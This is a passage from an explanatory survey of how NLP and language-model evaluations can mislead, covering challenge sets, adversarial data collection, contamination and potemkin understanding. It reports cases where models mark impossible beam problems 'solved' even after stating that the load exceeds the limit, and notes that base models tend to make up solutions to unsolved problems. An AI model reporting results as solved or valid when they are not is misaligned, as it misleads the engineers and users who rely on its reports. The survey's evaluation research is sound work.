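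| Directional expectation | Vocabulary | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

A program that called every text negative would pass all three of these tests. It would fail others in the grid, such as the one with short positive sentences, so a pass in one cell means little until the tester checks the neighbouring cells.

A real case of this appears in the results of Ribeiro and colleagues, who also tested whether RoBERTa could tell if two questions ask the same thing. It never failed on pairs with different meanings, like "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?" But it failed on 88.6% of pairs with the same meaning, where one question asks how to become "a positive person" and the other how to become "a person who is not negative". The perfect score on the first kind of pair probably doesn't show that RoBERTa understood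 negation, because a model that treated any added "not" as a difference in meaning would produce the same pattern of results.

Simple tests can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up on ordinary test items. On a standard set of film-review sentences, BERT was 91.5% accurate on sentences containing a negation. But it failed on 74.0% of template sentences in which a few neutral words separate the negation from the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

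The grid is meant to make testers think of weaknesses they would otherwise overlook, and some evidence suggests that it does. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with NLP experience two hours to test a model. Those without CheckList wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 significant bugs, while those with the list of skills and the template tools averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. In a session of about five hours using CheckList, a Microsoft team also found many previously unknown bugs in its own sentiment service, which it had already tested extensively.

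But the list of skills is only a starting point, and no one knows what a complete list would contain. The commercial sentiment services all passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the services are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail this test.

### People against a live model

Contrast sets and CheckList both depend on experts who know what to look for. Another approach is to let people try inputs on a model until it fails. Because they see its answers, they can adjust their inputs to find a weakness that nobody had suspected.

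Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a dataset (ANLI) this way, in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. A crowdworker receives a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees its probabilities. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
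3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the pair, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round against it.

The test set for each round contains only items that fooled the model and survived the check. In the table, "verified errors" is the percentage of all the workers' attempts that met both conditions. The last two columns give the accuracy of RoBERTa after training on all three rounds and older NLI data, first with the whole item and then with the hypothesis alone. Guessing would score 33%.

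| Round | Model under attack | Verified errors | Average tries per verified error | RoBERTa, full item | RoBERTa, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

The models became harder to fool. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, but that round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. The rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%.

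In the last two columns (rounds 2 and 3), RoBERTa did hardly better with the passage than without it, so its scores are very weak evidence that it used the passage at all. Nie and colleagues rejected poor training data as an explanation, because a model trained only on ANLI did well on MultiNLI, and concluded that the test items were too hard. But the hypothesis-only scores were well above chance, so adversarial collection did not keep artifacts out of the data.

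Training on ANLI also raised RoBERTa's score on the numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%. Nie and colleagues count this as progress, but the three rules that Liu and colleagues found would score slightly higher without using the numbers. The same training made almost no difference on the negation stress test.

Nie and colleagues hoped that repeated rounds would make the benchmark a moving target. If a model learned a shortcut that worked in one round, people would find sentences on which the shortcut failed and add them to the next round. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public web platform based on this idea. It began with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. Verified error rates ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech, but they aren't comparable across tasks because the models and instructions differed.

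Trained analysts tried to fool a hate speech model over four rounds, and the model was retrained after each. In the last three rounds, they also wrote minimally altered versions of about half of the entries with the opposite label, much as in a contrast set. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests. This is better evidence of progress than a falling error rate alone, because HateCheck's items did not come from the same rounds of attack and retraining.

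An error rate can also fall because the people attacking the model get tired or run out of ideas. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment that helps rule this out. Over 20 rounds, some workers attacked a model the researchers kept updating, while others attacked one that never changed. The workers' success rate fell against the updated model and stayed roughly constant against the fixed one, so the decline came from the model's improvement.

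*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves that progress can stall after three rounds when data collection and training simply take turns. Kiela and colleagues are therefore optimistic in arguing that annotators will eventually exploit, and so help to fix, any bias in a model. They also warn that annotators may focus so heavily on one weakness that the next model gets worse at handling older ones. They recommend testing on all the earlier rounds as well as the latest, along with good fixed test sets, but admit they cannot guarantee that items collected against today's models will suit future ones.

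Finding a model's errors costs more as models improve, because people need more attempts to find each one. Kiela and colleagues put the price of writing and checking an ANLI item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

A live attack that fails is stronger evidence of competence than a pass on a fixed set of the same size, because the attackers can change tactics. How much stronger depends on their skill, which is hard to measure. Most of the ANLI writers were ordinary crowdworkers, and Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to fool models much more often. The rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate after an unsuccessful attack, because attackers don't choose their sentences at random.

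### What these designs find in newer models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, applied all of these designs to more than 20 models. They started with the combinations of training and test data that other researchers had used to study robustness, and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

Fourteen of the combinations no longer revealed a problem. In each, at least one model scored over 90% on the standard test and lost no more than three points on data from another source. For example, the model T5-11B scored 96.0% on film-review sentences from the collection it had trained on and 95.3% on IMDb.

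Among models that scored at least 85% on their standard NLI test, the best results on HANS were 98.9% on the word-overlap part, but only 70.3% on the subsequence part and 71.2% on the constituent part. The best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test for spotting duplicate questions, but their accuracy on 53 CheckList tests for the same task went as low as 51%. On seven of those tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off and accuracy on some tests fell as size increased.

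Gupta and colleagues tested contrast sets on Flan-T5-11B, whose training had included the training data for all of the original datasets. Its consistency was clearly higher than the 2020 models' on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but it remained low on every dataset except IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step barely helped. The researchers compared consistency on whole sets with accuracy on the original items alone. Consistency requires every answer in a set to be right, so part of the gap would appear in any imperfect model. The improvement since 2020 is more informative because it is measured in consistency for both the old and new models.

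These models are small by current standards. Recent studies have used similar designs on larger models, most often to check whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested language models on groups of carefully checked paraphrases. Rewording changed whether the answer was right for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the groups contained conflicting answers. Testing only one wording of each question would not have revealed this instability.

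But a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models varied their answers when the researchers paraphrased benchmark questions, and that several of the most consistent models had low accuracy, which means they often repeated wrong answers. Invariance results therefore need to be read alongside accuracy scores, just as the result in one cell of a CheckList grid needs to be read alongside those in neighbouring cells.

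*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) avoids part of this problem by challenging only right answers. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects, and challenged each correct answer in eight follow-up messages. A model that abandons a correct answer has shown a weakness, but one that keeps it may either know the answer or just resist changing any answer. To distinguish the two, the test would also have to challenge wrong answers, which the model ought to change.

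*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents a contrast set that tests whether a model can tell misogynistic abuse in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, from text that quotes or condemns it. Older kinds of classifier reached a consistency of at most 0.82, while a frontier large language model scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers took the result as evidence that their labels were sound and that the test measured the right thing.

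However, the same language model had written the test items. It classified them without seeing the labels, but it could still have detected distinctions that it had written into the text. If it was wrong about how Hinglish speakers quote or condemn abuse, the same error could have affected both the items and its answers. Its perfect score shows that its answers were consistent with the items it wrote, which is much weaker evidence of competence than the same score on items written by Hinglish speakers.

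## High scores by large language models on human exams

Researchers trained each model in the earlier experiments mainly on one task and tested it on that task. Large language models learn from much of the web, and their developers report scores on tests written for people, including school and medical exams. A person who passes a medical exam probably knows some medicine, but the same inference may not hold for a model.

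*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers used to draw narrower conclusions from test scores. If a program classified X-rays well, they expected it to do well on similar X-rays, but they did not conclude that it understood vision. The paper sets out what would have to be true for an exam to show that a language model understands a subject.

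### Keystones and potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher needs only a few questions to catch it.

To make this precise, let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

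f: X → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people can have, both f\* and the human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept could get every question in S right.

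Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some expect eight syllables in the middle line, and others accept any poem of three lines. Two questions then form a keystone set. One shows a real haiku, which the first group rejects, and the other shows three long lines of free verse, which the second group accepts. But a model might accept any text with seventeen syllables. It would answer both questions correctly and still mistake a seventeen-syllable shopping list for a haiku.

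Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models can have. Keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. It would also be enough if every model misunderstanding were one that a person could have. A model that gets a whole keystone set right without having the correct interpretation has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

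This is why passing an exam can certify a person's understanding but not a model's. A keystone set rules out every misunderstanding on a list. The list for people is short and teachers know most of it, but nobody has the list for models.

A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should correctly answer about 95% of other questions from the same source. This prediction is of limited use because people usually want a model to do more than answer exam questions.

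### Defining a concept and applying it

When Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so correctly. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

To find out how common such gaps are, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone for each concept was a correct definition. Seven models wrote 224 definitions between them, and 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

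- classifying, or deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept
- generating an instance that meets given constraints, such as a game with a set number of players in which one has a strictly dominant strategy
- editing an example so that it does or does not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section

The "potemkin rate" measures how often a model fails at a task after defining the relevant concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

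The figure for classifying is twice the share of examples the models misclassified, which was about 27.5%. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equal to chance.

### Models that contradict themselves

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or no consistent idea at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Their "incoherence" score, which is the rate of disagreement doubled as before, averaged 0.22.

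They also built an automated procedure that needs no human graders:

1. Give a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.
2. If the answer is right, have the model write five related questions.
3. Have the model answer each question, and also write a slightly wrong answer.
4. Ask the same model, in a new query, to grade the answers.

Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong.

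The table gives the scores for both parts of the study. A score of 1 corresponds to chance level in the columns for classifying, incoherence and the automated procedure.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Incoherence | Automated procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
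| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the automated score of 0.62 a lower bound. They argue that when a model's answer and its own grade of that answer conflict, one of them shows a misunderstanding, while a wrong answer that the model grades as right goes unnoticed. But this argument applies at most to the 31% rate that was doubled to give the score, and it requires counting every careless slip as a misunderstanding. One right answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence of understanding, since a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

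### Objections to the study

The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* argues that a correct definition may not show understanding even in people, because students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The study it criticises, by Mancoridis and colleagues, had no human comparison group that could settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them.

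"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tested a stricter standard than a correct definition. A model had to define a concept and answer several classification questions correctly before its answers to ten more were checked. Models that met this standard did only modestly better on those ten, so the weakness of a single definition as a test doesn't fully explain the failures.

The post also objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse, and it gives halved figures for all three tasks. Halving is right for classifying. But the paper describes the doubling only for tasks where guessing would be right half the time, and its table mentions it only for classifying, so the 0.40 for generating and the 0.40 for editing are probably plain error rates. Another complaint is about the material on psychological biases, 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they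 are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled them, but whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias can be a matter of opinion.

If some people can define a concept and still misapply it, the models' failures are not potemkins in the strict sense. But they still show that a correct definition was a poor predictor of how well these seven models could use a concept, which is enough to undermine the usual interpretation of their exam scores.

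### Newer models and impossible designs

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, looked for a related gap in twelve newer models. They posed problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load or speed exceeded the limit at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. The models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, Yang and Wang asked only for the limit, to check that the models could calculate it. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

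| Model | Limits calculated precisely | Possible beams solved | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
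| Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 |

The last three models accepted beams loaded 10% or even 30% beyond the collapse limit, although their typical error in calculating that limit was at most 0.014%. In one reply, Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit, but still gave a value for the quantity that did not exist and marked the problem "solved".

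Some of the beam problems were ambiguous because they did not specify which of two beam sections governed the strength at the middle support. On the more generous reading, only six of the twenty beams were impossible, but each of the three models rejected at most one of those six. When Yang and Wang stated the rule explicitly, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

In a further test on new designs, the models were asked only whether the load or speed could be reached. Opus 5 rejected all 40 of its impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams, and neither rejected a workable one. Both models could therefore recognise an impossible design, but often did not act on this when asked for a full set of answers. An engineer who had just worked out that a beam would collapse would be unlikely to ignore that result.

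Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main set and a second, finer one. The rule of three puts an upper limit of about 4% on their failure rate for designs produced in the same way. The result provides little evidence about whether these models have similar gaps in other subjects.

### Exam questions in the training data

Language models may have been trained on the answers to the tests they are given, because many exams and benchmarks are on the web along with their answers. Such a model could pass any challenge set, as could a student who had stolen the answer key. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items in training data.

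Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results together with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this criterion. They also say that removing contaminated items would lower scores in science and technology by about 5.4 percentage points, but they got that figure by multiplying the accuracy, the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, not by rescoring any model.

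A question can be on the web without affecting a model's answer, so Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions, first in different words and then with the key terms described indirectly. They gave all three versions to six models. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6.

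These averages are questionable. The paper reports an average drop of 7.0 points, but its breakdown of the same experiment by subject gives 11.5, and it does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in how the experiment collected or scored its answers. The indirect versions may also simply be harder to understand. And GPT-4o, the only model that did not lose accuracy on either kind of rewrite, was answering questions it had written itself.

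In a third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a word in the question or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. By their criteria, an average of 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation. Much of this came from the hidden words, which models restored 47.4% of the time. The paper compares this rate with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who knows the subject could guess many of the words from the rest of the question. The models also reproduced the hidden wrong answer word for word for 14.2% of questions, which is harder to explain without memorisation.

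*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models more indirectly. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed on a multiple-choice question as fully as it could, and a second copy answered from that message alone. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined messages. With eight copies altering the question, ten of the twelve models did better than in the clean condition, even though damaging a question should not make it easier.

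Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments reactivated memories of the benchmark. This is possible, but several reworked copies of a question may also draw attention to what matters in it, which could help even with an unpublished question. Trying the procedure on newly written questions would help separate the two explanations. As it stands, the result gives reason to doubt a score but does not measure how much contamination inflated it.

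### Reworded arithmetic problems

A more direct way to check for memorised answers is to change the question so that the old answer is wrong. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, made 50 variants of each by filling in new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

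Most of the models did worse on the variants than on the originals, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce much of it. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each question right, the gap between its best and worst results on 50 sets of 100 would typically be about 16 points.

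The largest drops came from adding a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and even the strongest models did clearly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the language models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data.

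Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the variants with new names and numbers. Their analysis did not treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent tests. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. One model's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

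This weakens the original conclusion but does not reverse it. A drop too small to be statistically significant may still be real, and treating it as absent would repeat Ms Rosy's mistake about lead. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems containing irrelevant remarks, where the drops were largest, and tested no models with more than 30 billion parameters.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways. The strongest of the four models tested, o4-mini, got 98.0% of the originals right. Its scores, weighted toward the versions that had changed most, were 96.5% on paraphrases and 96.6% on problems with irrelevant sentences added. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3% when irrelevant sentences were added. These sentences may have been less misleading than the remark about small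 kiwis, but the results show that a stronger model can cope with a kind of change that makes a weaker one fail much more often.

Some of the altered problems had no answer. When essential information was missing, the models detected this in 92% to 95% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected it only 7% or 8% of the time, and usually did the arithmetic anyway. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged this, as the request for a full set of answers seems to have done in Yang and Wang's experiment. An ordinary exam cannot reveal this weakness, because every question on it has an answer.

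### Proofs that no answer key contained

The best evidence that models can reason comes from problems that nobody had solved before. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and by that definition AI systems can now reason. Nature reported that in 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had no earlier solution, so the chatbot could not have learned one from its training data.

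An isolated success does not show how often a system succeeds. The First Proof test gives some idea of the rate. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research whose proofs had never appeared in print or online, and experts graded the systems' attempts. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best system solved six or seven of the ten in the round that ended in June 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which lacked the best system's extra help, solved four or five.

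A new proof by a language model avoids the main problems with exam scores. Contamination can supply known techniques, which mathematicians also learn from other people's work, but a model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, but it has practically no chance of producing a long valid proof. Treating a proof as evidence of ability also doesn't require models to misunderstand things in the same ways as people. An exam answer matters mainly as a sign of some wider ability, and the inference from the answer to that ability can fail. A proof is valuable in itself, and anyone with the training can check it without knowing how the model found it.

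A proof of a previously unproved theorem shows that a system can do mathematics at that level, but not that it does so reliably or that the underlying model would succeed alone. Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends to answer that it is too hard or make up a solution. Developers therefore add other models that check its work and make it keep trying, so the ability belongs to the whole system, including the checks.

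It is also risky to infer that a system can handle easier tasks because it can prove a new theorem. A person who had solved an Erdős problem would almost certainly know to include the small kiwis in Oliver's total. But that expectation relies on knowing which abilities tend to occur together in people, and the pattern may be different in models. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

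This matters more when nobody checks the output. A mathematician can reject an invalid proof and let the system try again, but an engineer whose software accepts every reply marked "solved" may not discover a mistake until a beam fails.

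## When a low score misleads

Challenge sets have "negative predictive power" only when a low score is informative. It often is, but a model can also do badly because of a fault in the test or in how it was run. In Yang and Wang's study of impossible designs, Gemini 4 Argon rejected only 3 of 20 impossible beams. It accepted two and gave no answer on the other 15, ten times because it reached a 45-minute time limit and five times because of repeated errors in the software that ran it. Yang and Wang counted all 15 as misses. The same model rejected every impossible disk and calculated the limits precisely, so its score on the beams is poor evidence that it cannot recognise an impossible design.

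### Wrong and disputed answers

A model loses marks for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong, and it can also lose marks when the right answer is open to dispute. Yang and Wang treat the figures in their problems as exact, but this isn't stated in the original problems. If the figures are rounded, any beam in the main set loaded 3% or less beyond its limit might be sound. In one set, Fable 5.1 accepted all six beams loaded 0.03% beyond the limit and rejected all six loaded 0.1% beyond it. Accepting the first six was wrong according to the answer key, but an engineer might reasonably attribute such a small excess to rounding. Rounding doesn't excuse all of the model's mistakes, because it also missed some larger violations.

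Language tasks leave even more room for dispute. Bowman (2022) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from differences in judgement rather than clear mistakes. Even a careful, well-qualified annotator will disagree with the majority on some items, and the scoring will count those answers as errors.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent failures. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, and that a model answers 2% of the items incorrectly, independently of the labels. Out of 10,000 items, the model would be marked wrong on 196 that it answered correctly and 196 that it answered incorrectly. Its score would be about 96%, close to its true accuracy of 98%. But if someone built a challenge set from only the items marked wrong, half of the labels would be wrong,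 and a model that answered every item correctly would score 50%.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

Adversarial collection selects items in a similar way, although its human checkers remove some of the bad labels. Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, argues that the resulting scores would mislead even if every label were right. If a model makes any mistakes, people can collect enough of them to fill a test set, and the model will score zero on it. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would score the same as one that is right half the time. Models similar to the one used to collect the items will also do badly, whatever their ability.

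The same procedure could give a person a score of zero by collecting the items on which that person disagrees with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman extends the criticism to rankings. If people collect items that fool one of two equally able models, the other will score higher because it makes some different mistakes. Bowman calls such patterns "ranking artifacts". Bowman also warns that common collection software makes it easy to accidentally mark the target model wrong on debatable items.

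The objection does not apply to every challenge set. McCoy and colleagues based the HANS templates on patterns in the training data, not on sentences that a model had already got wrong, so the selection of items did not guarantee that BERT would score near zero.

Adversarial sets also have uses that don't depend on absolute scores. Bowman considers them promising for training models, studying how they fail, and comparing the robustness of a known group of models. Each correctly labelled item that fools a model is a counterexample to the claim that it can handle the whole task. The share of attempts that fool the model is also informative, because the selection of items does not fix it in advance.

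For benchmarks, Bowman recommends a slower method in which researchers decide which features of language matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. Attacks on models could help researchers choose what to include. A percentage score on such a test has a clear meaning, although the sample may miss rare failures that attackers would find.

### Underclaiming

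Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for statements that imply the best current systems are less capable than they are. Some of these statements rely on old results. On one version of Jia and Liang's adversarial reading test, the best model in their 2017 study had an F1 score of 39. BERT reached 64, and XLNet, a model from 2019, reached 69. Later papers nevertheless cited the 2017 failures as though they applied to neural networks in general. In 2020 Tal Linzen, who helped create HANS, cited the 2017 failures to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the adversarial test than on ordinary SQuAD questions, but the 2017 model's score had dropped by 42.

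Research on models' weaknesses also tends to lag behind the models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Newer models can do much better. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa reached 96%. A reader who compares the successes of new models with the failures of old ones may wrongly conclude that the successes are an illusion.

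Other papers misread adversarial scores. One cited the ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, without considering how people had collected the items. Others misuse Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's theoretical argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument doesn't show how well a system will do on a task that involves only text.

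Bowman gives several reasons why underclaiming is harmful. Researchers may waste time on problems that newer models no longer have. They may also lose credibility with the people they most need to persuade. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust experts who insist that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

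The other main concern is preparation. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* predicts that better language technology will disrupt education, medicine and law, and make surveillance and misinformation more effective. It also discusses the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Technical and political work on such problems has to start early, and people are unlikely to start it if they believe the systems don't work.

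Bowman's paper treats hype as a problem, worst in company publicity and the media. It also proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state three things: what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes because researchers usually check whether a new model can repeat its predecessor's successes but seldom check whether it repeats the failures.

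### Competence and performance

A failure can mislead even if the model is new, the label is right and nobody selected the item unfairly. Linguists use "competence" in a narrower sense than the one that matters to most evaluators, to mean what a speaker knows about a language. They distinguish it from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge under the limits of memory, attention and time. For example, most people understand "the cat that the dog chased" but lose track when a sentence has three such clauses nested inside one another. Linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar.

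In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. Image classifiers sometimes label an abstract pattern as a familiar object, which seems very unlike human vision. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can call the image a pattern. When researchers made people choose from the classifier's list, people tended to pick the same labels it did. Firestone argues that a comparison is fair only if people and machines work under similar constraints.

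The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a similar point about language models. They use the term "auxiliary factors" for conditions that prevent a model from showing an ability it has. A test may require an extra skill. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is grammatical has to understand the question as well as the grammar. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. A model may also lack room to write out intermediate steps, or one process inside it may interfere with another.

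Yang and Wang's experiment shows how the format of an answer can have this effect. Each beam problem asked for four quantities. Three still had valid answers after the beam collapsed, but the models had to give a single status for all four. This may help explain why Opus 5 accepted nearly all the impossible beams in this format, yet recognised impossible designs when asked only about feasibility.

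The format was probably not the only cause. Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible design. In 27, the model stated the violation or gave figures that showed it, but still answered "solved". In another 29, the answers fitted a different version of the problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support. The other 18 contained no sign that the model had checked the limit. Clearer instructions about when to decline, or a separate status for each quantity, raised the rejection rate on the original beams, but not consistently on new designs.

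Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, accept tests that measure how a language model performs, but reject using them to draw conclusions about its linguistic competence. They think a model has no such competence in the human sense. Linguists designed their traditional tests to investigate human competence, and language models don't acquire language the way people do. Models and people may produce similar sentences by different processes, just as birds and aeroplanes fly by different means. If they are right, neither a low score nor a high one is evidence of whether a model has linguistic competence.

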